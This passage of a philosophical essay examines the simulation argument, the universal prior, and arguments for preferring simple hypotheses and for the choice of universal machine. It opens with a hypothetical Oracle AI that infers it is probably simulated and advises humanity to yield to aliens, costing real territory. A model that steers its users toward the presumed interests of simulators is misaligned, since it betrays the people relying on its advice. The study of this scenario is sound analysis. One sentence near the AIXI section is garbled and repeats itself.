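Matolcsi thinks that simple universes and output channels distract from a more general argument. He imagines a superintelligent AI, the Oracle, that always gives its best prediction. Humanity must either go to war with an alien civilisation or give in to its demands, and it asks the Oracle which choice the president will approve of ten years from now. The Oracle expects humanity to win a war. But it reasons that simulations of an Oracle facing an important question take few resources to run, so it is probably in one. If the simulators' values are closer to the aliens', they may show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, and humanity does so and loses territory in the real world.

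The people who asked the Oracle the question have different evidence from the Oracle. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a good argument if he existed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a similar concern about AI systems trained to predict data, which might infer that their data come from a simulation and predict that its operators are about to alter the world.

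The number of simulations could be overwhelming even on cautious assumptions. Suppose that one civilisation in a billion harvests the light of ten billion suns for a billion years, and uses a billionth of that energy to simulate minds that seem to live in a civilisation's most important thousand years. Averaged over all civilisations, these simulations would use about 20 million times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a thousand years.

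This calculation works if there really are billions of civilisations and one in a billion runs such simulations. If one in a billion is only my credence that anyone will ever run them, then most of my credence is in a reality without them. The huge number of simulations in the unlikely case changes this only if I also accept something like the self-indication assumption. A prior over all computable universes includes many civilisations, but it weights their universes instead of simply counting them.

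A commenter also objected that, without evidence about the simulators' goals, any goal is as likely as its opposite. Matolcsi replied that all simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and does it. Simulators might share that wish, but the Oracle's advice about the war depends on more specific knowledge of their values.

### Acting as if nobody is simulating us

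Matolcsi does not think people should change their plans. Suppose I assign a one-in-a-million chance to living outside any simulation, but my decisions there would affect a billion times as many lives. In expectation, the effects outside would count about a thousand times as much as those inside. Matolcsi says he would refuse a $100 bet that a message from the simulators will soon appear in the sky, even though he thinks there is a decent chance it will, because money is worthless to someone who is about to stop existing. He concludes that the Oracle's users should have asked which decision had the best expected consequences instead of which would probably look best afterwards.

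This reasoning works for someone who cares about the total amount of good. Tarsney's average utilitarian would draw the opposite conclusion, because one life has more effect on the average in a small world. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for a selfish person. The advice also doesn't make a simulation less probable, so it doesn't help a reasoner that only wants to know where it is.

### Would a simulated world be unreal?

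In *Structuralism as a response to skepticism* (2018), Chalmers argues that most of our beliefs would be true even in scenarios like that of Descartes's demon. He starts from the view that physical theories describe only structure, meaning how things affect one another, and not what those things are in themselves. A photon is whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons. In a simulation, patterns of bits play this role, so photons exist and are made of bits, as are tables. Someone in a simulation who believes there is a table in front of them is right, even if they don't know that computation underlies it.

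Mill's definition of matter as a possibility of sensation also made such beliefs true. But Chalmers's table is more than that, because the computer's states cause the sensations. The table also continues to exist between looks if the simulators compute it when nobody is looking. Vogel said that files in a computer have only a stand-in for location. Chalmers would call the stand-in a location if it governs how things move, which things interact and where they appear to be.

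In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers answers several critics, including Terry Horgan, who holds that experience acquaints us directly with space and that nothing in a computer is arranged the way our experience presents things. Chalmers replies that experience presents space as Euclidean and the same for every observer, but relativity has shown that the ordinary world has no such space. People still have heights, so ordinary statements about size do not require space to be that way.

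Peacocke objects by imagining a two-dimensional world of sounds that interact only when they are close in pitch. Pitch then works much like a third dimension, but it isn't a direction in space. Chalmers replies that if we discovered that pitch had always been one of our own three dimensions, and had always produced our experience of depth, we would say we had learned what this dimension consists of. He is less sure about a case in which pitch plays no part in how we perceive space.

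Chalmers's view protects fewer of my beliefs in a small simulation. If the simulators include only New York, nothing plays the role of San Francisco, and my beliefs about its streets are false. Helton argues in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat* that Chalmers's approach also fails to secure knowledge of other minds, so solipsism remains a threat even if tables are real. Chalmers agrees that structure alone cannot show that anyone else is conscious. But he thinks I can make some progress by working out from my own case which physical processes accompany experience, and looking for the same processes in other people.

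## Why should simpler universes be more probable?

A reasoner that uses the universal prior compares the ordinary world with demons, worldless programs and simulators by counting the bits in the program for each. These counts matter only if shorter programs deserve more probability, and a sceptic who accepts every calculation can still ask why they should.

### Too many long hypotheses

One answer is that very long programs must be improbable however the reasoner spreads probability over infinitely many programs. At most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, because otherwise the total would exceed one. Every program longer than the longest of these must therefore have a probability below 1/1,000. The same argument holds for one in a million or any smaller positive probability. The online post *A Proof of Occam's Razor* uses it to conclude that hypotheses become less probable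 as their complexity tends to infinity.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves the reasoner almost completely free to choose a prior. Suppose that every string of n bits describes a different law, and that each extra bit doubles a law's probability up to 1,000 bits and divides it by four after that. Laws shorter than 1,000 bits then get 1/7 of the total probability, those of exactly 1,000 bits get 3/7, and longer ones get 3/7. These probabilities add up to one, but a 1,000-bit law is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as a 100-bit law.

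The peak could be anywhere. If it were at a million bits, well above Hutter's guess of 160,000 for known physics, a demon's universe that needed 20 bits more than the ordinary one would be about a million times more probable. The reasoner could also make probability fall at a different rate beyond the peak, dividing by three or by a hundred instead of four.

The argument gives no reason to order universes by length. A commenter on the post observes that any probability distribution over an infinite list favours the items near the beginning, whatever the order. For example, a reasoner could start its list with a million universes ruled by demons. The argument also wouldn't apply if there were only finitely many hypotheses. A commenter on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* finds it absurd that a principle for everyday thinking should depend on whether the universe is finite.

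Successful long-run prediction does not require a preference for short laws either, because Solomonoff's convergence theorem needs only a positive prior for the true law. The table compares the prior that peaks at 1,000 bits with one that favours short laws, in which all the laws of length n share a total probability proportional to 1/n². For a deterministic true law, it gives the maximum number of times that a reasoner using each prior could assign the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less.

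| Length of the true law | Prior that favours short laws | Prior that peaks at 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 | 1,991 |
| 1,000 bits | 1,020 | 1,001 |

Favouring short laws leads to at most 19 extra mistakes if the true law is long, and may prevent almost 2,000 if it is short. This is because there are so many long laws that favouring them raises the probability of each one only slightly. This is a practical reason to favour short laws, and it does not assume that the truth is simple. But it doesn't show that short laws are more probable. It also gives no reason to prefer the ordinary universe to a demon's perfect imitation, since both lead to the same predictions.

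### Random programs or random strings?

Another argument for simplicity starts from the coin-flip definition of the universal prior. Under this definition, a random program is more likely to print a given simple string than a given patternless string of the same length. Levin proved that a random program prints a string x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the string's description length.

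Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derived similar weights by counting the bits that short programs leave unread. Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor*, considers the objection that unread bits are not part of a program, so they should not count. He avoids it by holding an election. Every program that is exactly n bits long, reads all its bits and reproduces the observations so far gets one vote on what comes next. Shorter programs get no vote. If n is large and carries no information about the candidates, the number of votes for an output x is still

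votes for x ≈ 2^(n − K(x) − K(n))

up to a constant factor. A continuation whose shortest program is 30 bits shorter than its rival's therefore gets about a billion times as many votes.

In the proof, these votes come from long programs that consist of the shortest program for x, an instruction to read up to the nth bit, and filler that has no effect on the output. Each possible value of the filler gives another program, and so another vote. Leuenberger thus answers the objection about unread bits, but because the filler still does nothing, a critic can say that one simple theory is being counted many times. If each possible history of a given length had one vote, however many programs printed it, simple histories would have no advantage.

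Giving each history the same probability amounts to drawing universes from random strings. A reasoner with this prior can never learn anything, because even after a million sunrises it gives another one a probability of 1/2. Drawing universes from random programs makes learning possible, because the machine that runs the programs turns random input into orderly output. But a machine that reliably follows instructions already obeys laws, and the sceptic wants to know why universes should come from such a machine.

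The dialogue in *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* suggests an answer from physics, quoting Seth Lloyd, who compares quantum fluctuations to monkeys typing at a computer instead of a typewriter. The laws of physics process these random events into galaxies and living things. This may explain why patterns are common in a universe with such laws, but not why a universe should have those laws. A reasoner who is still choosing a prior cannot take Lloyd's physics for granted.

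### Simplicity has worked so far

It is circular to trust simple theories because they have predicted well, though most people would give that reason. David Hume explained the problem with this kind of argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). I expect bread to nourish me tomorrow because it has nourished me before, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. If I defend that assumption by saying that it has held until now, I am using it again. The defence of simplicity also relies on memory, as a participant in *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction* points out, so Russell's solipsist of the moment could not use it.

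Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

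Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler seems to depend on the language one starts with. In English, "grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise, would need a date to define "green". The choice of machine raises a similar problem for the universal prior. The record of simple theories is ambiguous in the same way, since every past success also fits the rule that simple theories predict well until 2100 and badly afterwards.

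Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, shows how one observation can support opposite expectations. Someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If every proportion of red was equally likely at the start, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. Similarly, a reasoner might be certain that each day's sunrise depends on drawing a "yes" slip from a barrel, without replacement. Each sunrise would then use up a "yes" slip and make the next sunrise less likely.

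Yudkowsky imagines beings who always expect the opposite of what past experience suggests, and who also consider simple theories less likely to be true. Their predictions keep failing. When someone asks why they keep such a prior, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They consider this a good reason because they believe a long run of failures makes success more likely.

Beings like this would have to be very stubborn. Suppose one of them believes in a barrel with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" slips, but allows one chance in a billion that the sun rises every day. If the barrel is real, the probability of the next sunrise in an unbroken run is never above 1/2, so after 30 sunrises the barrel is less probable than a sun that rises every day. Bayes' rule allows the being to keep its view for years, but only if it gives almost no probability to any lawful alternative.

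### Reasoning that examines itself

Yudkowsky admits that his defence of simplicity is circular. He trusts simplicity because it has worked, and he assumes a simple universe to explain why it works and how evolution could have produced brains that could use it. He thinks this differs from ordinary circular reasoning. His example of the ordinary kind is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One states that everything on the sheet is true, and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the paper to helium, so it could be right only by coincidence. Brains are connected to the world by natural selection, which would quickly have eliminated animals that expected the opposite of what usually happens.

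He also leaves the principle open to revision. If the future stopped resembling the past, and he somehow survived, he would begin to doubt that it should. But he could only examine the principle with the mind he has. He remarks that "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock," and does not expect to find a justification that starts from nothing.

This is a reasonable account of how people can criticise their own thinking while using it, but it gives them no neutral way to refute the anti-inductive beings, who can also reflect on their methods and approve of them. Yudkowsky's appeal to evolution also helps little if a reasoner trusts only its own thoughts, because evolution is then part of one hypothesis about the world and cannot help set that hypothesis's prior.

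### The fewest changes of mind

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, try to justify preferring simple theories without assuming that they are probable. They consider the usual Bayesian arguments circular, because a prior that favours complex theories gives the opposite result. They ask instead which methods lead to the truth most directly.

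Suppose two scientists want to know whether a law is linear, quadratic or cubic. A slight bend in the data may take arbitrarily long to appear, but once it does, it permanently rules out a linear law. Each scientist must use a method that eventually settles on the true law, whichever it is. The first always accepts the simplest law that fits the data, while the second starts with a quadratic law.

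| What the data show | Begins with the simplest law | Begins with a quadratic law |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line, for a long time | Linear | Quadratic, then linear |
| An effect that rules out a linear law | Quadratic | Quadratic |
| An effect that rules out a quadratic law | Cubic | Cubic |
| Changes of mind | 2 | 3 |

The scientist who starts with a quadratic law must eventually switch to a linear one, or they would never find the truth if the law were linear. If a bend appears after the switch, they have to switch back. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove, under certain conditions on the set of theories, that no method does better in the worst case, at any level of complexity, than accepting the simplest theory and keeping it until the data refute it. Any method that departs from this rule can be forced into extra changes of mind. The result also covers methods that choose theories partly at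 random.

The guarantee covers only the worst case. If the law is quadratic and the bend appears immediately, a scientist who began with a quadratic law never has to change their mind. The theorem also doesn't show that the simplest theory is probable at any stage. Some people would rather be right today than avoid changing their minds later. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reply that a true belief is not knowledge if further true information could force someone to give it up.

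A more serious limit is that counting changes of mind gives a reasoner no reason to start with the ordinary universe rather than the demon's perfect imitation. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson distinguish theories by the effects they predict, and the theories describing these two universes predict the same ones, so no experience could make anyone switch between them.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems state that all methods of learning do equally well when averaged over all possible data. Suppose a reasoner has seen nine 1s. Two strings of ten binary digits fit this, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. If all strings are equally probable, either prediction has a 1/2 chance of being right. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states a general version, in which every method has an expected error rate of three quarters when there are four possible answers, for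 example.

These theorems show that a preference for simplicity gains nothing if universes are random strings, but they do not show that universes are random. Because so few strings have short programs, a reasoner who gives every string the same probability is almost certain that there is no pattern to find, so this choice is not neutral. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur in the real world. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that a bias towards simplicity can do much better than chance if the learner has reason to expect a pattern below the maximum complexity.

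Rathmanner and Hutter object that the theorems ignore structure and so make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. But someone who believes the universe is a random string can accept that the past was orderly. On that view, an orderly past was as probable as any other particular past and is no evidence about tomorrow, so Hume's problem of induction remains.

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that does not depend on the truth being simple. Suppose a reasoner writes down 1,000 rules before seeing any data, and one of them correctly predicts 200 random examples. A rule that is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time has less than one chance in a billion of doing this, so the chance that any such rule on the list does it is below one in a million. There are few short rules, so a reasoner that considers only short ones gets this protection. *A Decision Theoretic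 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sterkenburg's claim that his learning-theoretic argument for simplicity does not assume that the best hypothesis is simple. However, 1,000 complicated rules would provide the same protection. The calculation also assumes that future examples will come from the same source as past ones, which Hume's sceptic does not grant.

No computable method of prediction can succeed in every computable universe. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which every bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less, so the predictor never learns the pattern. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and applying that rule, so it need be only slightly longer than the predictor's own program. A reasoner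 with a short program must therefore fail in some universes that also have short programs, however strongly it favours simplicity. Solomonoff's method avoids this result only because no program can compute it.

### Accepting a prior without proof

Many philosophers conclude that no prior can have an absolute justification. Sterkenburg traces this view to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. They held that a rational person's probabilities must be consistent with one another and change with evidence in the right way, but that rationality does not determine which probabilities the person starts with. A prior expresses assumptions about the world, and conclusions from evidence are justified relative to those assumptions.

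Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, applies this view to the argument that Solomonoff's theorem justifies favouring simplicity. According to that argument, Solomonoff's method favours simple sequences and reliably finds the truth, so favouring simplicity must lead to the truth. But the method is also a mixture of all the laws that a computer can approximate from below, and the theorem shows that it is reliable if one of those laws generates the data. Sterkenburg concludes that the apparent preference for simplicity is really an assumption about which laws are possible. The theorem shows reliability only under that assumption, so it cannot justify the assumption.

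A reasoner can still have grounds for criticising a prior, for example if it makes learning very slow by giving every lawful universe almost no probability. This criticism does not apply to someone who gives every hypothesis a reasonable chance but thinks the demon's perfect imitation is somewhat more probable than the ordinary universe. A reasoner who prefers the ordinary universe because it is simpler can explain that preference, but cannot prove the other person wrong.

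## Does the choice of language make the prior arbitrary?

A reasoner who prefers the ordinary universe because it is simpler must choose a universal machine on which to measure simplicity. A universe may have a short program on one machine and a long one on another, much as an idea may take one word in one language and a whole sentence in another. Each of the infinitely many universal machines defines its own universal prior.

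### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The invariance theorem limits how far two machines can disagree. Suppose machine A can imitate machine B after reading a translator program of c bits. Any program for B then works on A with the translator in front of it, so for every string x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The same argument works in the other direction, though the translator may have a different length. A string's description lengths on the two machines therefore differ by at most a constant, which is the same for a ten-digit string as for the history of a universe. This also means A's prior for x is at least 2^(−c) times B's.

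A constant can still be large enough to matter. Suppose a friend tells me there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On an ordinary machine, a program for my universe and my place in it takes L bits, and adding Bigfoot in that room at this moment takes 100 more. My friend's machine reads one extra bit at the start of every program. If the bit is 0, it runs the rest as an ordinary machine would, and if the bit is 1, it does the same but puts Bigfoot in the next room.

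| Machine | Program without Bigfoot | Program with Bigfoot | Prior odds against Bigfoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L bits | L + 100 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 |
| My friend's | L + 1 bits | L + 1 bits | 1 to 1 |

My friend's machine is universal, because a program that starts with 0 can do anything the ordinary machine can. Yet our odds differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An observation that is twice as probable without Bigfoot provides one bit of evidence against him, so my friend needs about 100 bits to reach the odds I started with. Past observations of empty rooms provide none, because the two universes share the same history until now. Opening the door would probably provide more than enough, but someone worried about being eaten wants an answer before opening it.

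The usual defence is that such differences stop mattering with enough data. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence only by a constant. In this example, the program without Bigfoot is one bit longer on my friend's machine. This raises the limit on how often my friend can give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less by only one, but the extra mistake could be the one about the next room.

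Sterkenburg explains why the theorem reassures people more than it should. For any two fixed machines, the description lengths per bit of experience converge as the record of experience grows. But someone making a decision has a fixed record, and if we choose the machines after fixing the record, the description lengths can differ by any amount. He also notes that for any two universal priors there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge, although every computable law gives such sequences a total probability of zero.

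The guarantee is weaker still for the choice between the ordinary universe and a demon's perfect imitation of it. The demon's universe may take 20 more bits to describe on an ordinary machine, but a machine with a built-in demon, like my friend's with its built-in Bigfoot, gives the two universes equal priors. No observation can settle this disagreement, so two reasoners with different machines can come to expect the same future and still disagree permanently about which universe they are in.

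### The search for a natural machine

Most people would call my friend's machine contrived. Allowing only simple machines doesn't solve the problem, because a machine's simplicity is measured by the length of its description, which depends on the machine that reads it. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but they point out that someone must then choose the reference machine.

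Another suggestion is to use a familiar programming language because the known laws of physics are short in it. This uses the same evidence twice, first to choose a prior that makes those laws probable and then to support the universes to which that prior gives high probability. Someone who expected their desk to turn into an elephant could choose a language in which that event was short to describe.

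Müller made a more ambitious attempt in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, years before he developed his theory of self states. He begins with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine fed with random bits prints this string with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A contrived machine could print it whenever its program starts with 0 and behave like the ordinary machine whenever it starts with 1, which makes the string's probability greater than 1/2. But the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one, which needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine. Müller hoped that unnatural machines would be hard to imitate in general.

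To turn this into a measure, he used the fact that a machine that has read part of its input can be treated as a new machine that reads the rest. Feeding it random bits therefore turns it into one machine after another. When only one of the two possible next bits leads to another universal machine, the process takes that bit. If the process spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as weights. Averaging all the universal priors with these weights would give a single prior that did not depend on the starting machine.

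Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless series of machines in which each can turn into the next. The probability of this step approaches one so quickly along the series that the process may never leave it. He compares the construction to a computer virus, because each machine imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

He also found a more general obstacle. If we relabel the outputs of every machine, for example by swapping 0s and 1s, the relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. A method based only on imitation must therefore give a string and its relabelled version the same probability. But relabelling can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings cannot all have the same positive probability. Some smaller collections of machines have definite long-run shares, but relabelling such a collection produces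 another that is just as good and gives different probabilities.

A reasoner that turns its experiences into bits must choose how to encode them, just as physicists must when they describe a box of gas as a string of bits. The physicists can list the positions of the particles before or after the velocities, and nothing about the gas favours either order. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail. Some relabellings do seem harmless, such as swapping 0s and 1s, while one that gives a million coin tosses the short name "0" does not. But this distinction can't be used to defend the prior, because the harmless relabellings are just the simple ones, and identifying them requires the measure of simplicity that the distinction was meant to provide.

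### A machine that ruins an agent

A reasoner that only predicts sees the next bit regardless of its prediction. But AIXI, the ideal agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of machine can therefore mislead AIXI forever.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always press the left button", and rewards between 0 and 1. They define a hypothesis under which the world behaves as AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses predicts while AIXI obeys the rule. After the first act of disobedience, the world gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. Their new prior gives the hell hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The new prior is still universal because it gives some weight to every environment in the usual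 mixture.

As long as AIXI obeys, the two hypotheses predict the same percepts, so their odds stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI remains about 99 per cent sure that pressing the right button leads to hell. It therefore expects an average reward of at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01, from pressing that button. It will keep pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time. The machine that produces this behaviour needs only about 7 bits to imitate the original one.

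If AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a prior of this kind can hold it to a rule that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all plans. It first reads one random bit for each step of AIXI's lifetime, then uses these bits to scramble AIXI's actions, so every plan has the same expected reward. They regard both machines as unnatural, but they have no general test for unnaturalness.

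*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the general conclusion, that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds no invariance theorem possible for AIXI.

 

Exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents Thompson sampling as a way to reduce the damage from a bad prior. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sooner or later press the right button, but if hell is real, a single press is enough to send it there. Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough regardless of the choice of machine has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

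### Putnam's argument

No program can compute the resulting prior, whichever machine the reasoner chooses. In 1963 Putnam proved that no method a computer could follow would eventually detect every computable pattern. He directed the argument at Carnap, who had gone on from the *Aufbau* to look for a logic of induction. It implies that any prior that can learn every computable pattern must itself be uncomputable.

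His proof is easy to follow when applied to a reasoner who treats every bias of a device that prints 0s and 1s as equally likely. This reasoner's probability that the next digit is a 1 is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. In the table, the next digit is always the one the reasoner considers less probable, and ties go to 0.

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next digit |
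|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is 010101 and so on, a simple pattern that this reasoner will never learn. We could add the pattern to its hypotheses, but there would be another pattern that the improved predictor could not learn.

A computer can at least approximate the universal prior from below, but Sterkenburg proves that no program can do the same for its predictions, each of which divides one value of the prior by another. Suppose a program could. We could then write 1s until its rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, write a 0, and repeat these steps forever. The estimate would always pass 1/2 eventually, because the prior's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the 1s continue. A program can generate this sequence, so the probability the prior gives to each next symbol should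 also approach 1, yet it gives every 0 a probability below 1/2.

Someone using the prior has to decide when an estimate is good enough to act on. If a program can make that decision, the whole method is computable and has a blind spot. If no program can, it is hard to see how anyone could follow the method.

### Universes that no program can compute

The universal prior also leaves out universes whose laws no program can follow, even with random input. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines an advanced alien civilisation that offers to sell us black boxes that answer questions about whether a given program will ever halt. No program can answer this correctly for every program. Our best scientists examine a free sample and find no evidence against the aliens' claim. If the aliens have been honest about everything else, it seems unreasonable to be certain that they are wrong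 about this. But a reasoner with the universal prior gives probability zero to the box answering every possible question correctly.

The reasoner would still predict the sample's answers well. Suppose the scientists ask about the first million programs on a list, which would take them about 114 years. Anyone who knows how many of the million halt can work out which ones do by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped. Writing down that count takes about 20 bits. If the rest of a program that outputs the answers took 200 bits, the reasoner would give the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 220 times in a million.

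The owner of a box could also calculate digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a certain universal machine halts when it reads random bits. No program can compress these digits by more than a constant number of bits, so a reasoner with the universal prior would predict them little better than it predicts coin tosses, and far worse than the box's owner. The universal prior does almost as well as any computable method, but this guarantee doesn't cover a method that consults the box, because such a method is not computable.

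The reasoner could add universes with such boxes to its hypotheses. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* explains why the need for such additions may never end, using Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. If we base a broader prior on a richer logic, that logic cannot define truth for its own statements either, so a device that recognised all the true ones would fall outside the new prior. People seem able to take the aliens' claim seriously at every stage, but this may only mean that they can understand the claim without having a rule for assigning it a probability.

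### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior depends on the choice of machine and cannot be computed. Its defenders usually answer the first problem by appealing to convergence and the second by appealing to approximation. Sterkenburg describes Neth's 2023 dilemma, according to which these answers undermine each other.

The appeal to convergence relies on the invariance theorem, which implies that each universal prior gives every event at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. The same events therefore have probability zero under every universal prior. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that two reasoners with different universal priors can each be certain that their predictions will converge as they see more of the same data.

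Approximating the universal prior means replacing it with something a computer can calculate, for example by limiting how long each program can run. Putnam's argument shows that any such substitute gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two substitutes can give probability zero to different sequences, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that they will agree.

| | Universal priors | Computable substitutes |
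|---|---|---|
| Can a program calculate them? | No | Yes |
| Do they allow for every computable sequence? | Yes | No |
| Must any two come to agree, with probability one? | Yes | No |

Suppose one reasoner uses the rule from the table of digits, and a second gives weights of 1/2 each to that rule and to the alternating pattern. Both see 20 digits that alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. The first reasoner gives a probability of 1/2 to the next digit being a 0. The second is now more than 99.9999 per cent sure of the alternating pattern, because the rule gave those 20 digits a probability of only about one in 3.9 million. If the digits keep alternating, the same evidence moves the two reasoners towards complete disagreement, since the second becomes ever more certain that the pattern will always continue while the first still gives that possibility a probability of zero.

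These two rules are much cruder than anything a defender would propose. Better approximations may agree in practice, but the dilemma shows that nothing guarantees they will. A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would assume more about the world than computability, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such extra assumptions.

Another reply is that the approximations are only tools. On this view, my real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and I use a computer to estimate them, as I might use one to estimate pi. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can have an uncomputable prior, since everything it does presumably follows from something computable. The comparison with pi is also imperfect, because a program can calculate pi to within any error we choose, but no program can do this for the universal prior.

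### How much can a defender keep?

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, had already concluded that the theory provides no universal method of prediction and no justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. He also criticised the idea that simplicity means having a short description. In his 2026 chapter, he explains that description lengths and probabilities can be converted into each other. We can give a hypothesis with probability 1/8 a name of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 a name of 10 bits. Any prior then favours hypotheses with short names, so saying that a prior favours simplicity tells us little until we know the language.

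Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard", an ideal that nobody can reach but that real methods can approach. Such ideals can be useful. Aiming for perfect consistency, for example, can improve someone's reasoning even if they never achieve it. Sterkenburg objects that Solomonoff's ideal excludes no computable method, because for any such method we can design a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. In his view, the advice to approach the standard amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a method makes and where they are likely to hold.

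Even if there is no single universal prior, a defender can argue that the choice among reasonable machines has little effect on the prior. Very small universal machines exist, and someone who designs a machine without a particular conclusion in mind is unlikely to build in a bias towards, say, universes containing Bigfoot. This argument relies on a sense of "reasonable" that nobody has defined, but every other way of choosing a prior relies on something similar.

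The defender can also check which conclusions would hold on a different machine. In the earlier illustration with 10,000,000 bits of experience, the universe and pointer had an advantage of 1,870,000 bits over the worldless program. If the translators between two machines take 10,000 bits in total, that advantage is at least 1,860,000 bits on either machine. But changing machines could reverse the 20-bit advantage of the ordinary universe over the demon's, or the 40-bit advantage of Bob's ordinary future over a Boltzmann brain's.

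## What do the weights on universes mean?

Two reasoners with different universal machines give different weights to the same universes. At most one of them is right if the weights describe something outside the reasoners, but they may have no factual disagreement if the weights express what each reasoner values. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four things the weights could mean, all of which he had considered or held at some time.

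| What the weights are | What "the real world" means | What is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about which universe exists, if only one does | The only universe there is | Which universe exists |
| Beliefs about which universe I am in, if all exist | The universe around me | Why I am more likely to be in one than another |
| Degrees of reality | No single universe, because each is real to some degree | Why some are more real than others |
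| How much I care about each universe, if all exist | Nothing special, because all are real and some matter more to me | Which ones I care about |

Dai finds all four arbitrary for a similar reason. A prior is supposed to represent the beliefs of someone who has observed nothing, yet anyone who inspects it can extract information from it. For example, the universal prior reveals which universal machine its owner used, and Dai asks where that information came from. Evolution could have put it into our genes, but he thinks we can trust such a prior only if evolution works roughly like Bayes' rule, and that process would also require a prior. He leans towards the caring reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

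One reader suggested that the four readings differ only in how they use the word "real", which could mean "in the world I inhabit", "possible", "likely" or "important to me". Dai told another reader that the choice between readings matters because it affects how to look for the right prior. On the caring reading, choosing a prior is a question of moral philosophy.

### Why suppose that every universe exists?

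The physicist Max Tegmark claims that every mathematical structure exists and that our universe is one of them, which is one motive for the readings on which all universes are real. Anyone who believes in a single universe must explain why this one exists instead of another. Reducing Suffering's *why does physics exist* suggests that the two simplest possibilities are that nothing exists and that everything does. Dai adds that most possible universes are lifeless, so if only one exists, we are very lucky to be alive. If all of them exist, some are certain to contain life.

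This explanation may be too easy. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) discusses a similar worry about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which gives every branch a weight. Almost any observation occurs in some branch, so an observation should not count as strong support for the theory merely because it occurs in a branch with a tiny weight. Tegmark's universes need weights for the same reason, but it is unclear where these would come from. Peter Woit, in a review of Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe*, calls a measure on all mathematical structures "nonsensical".

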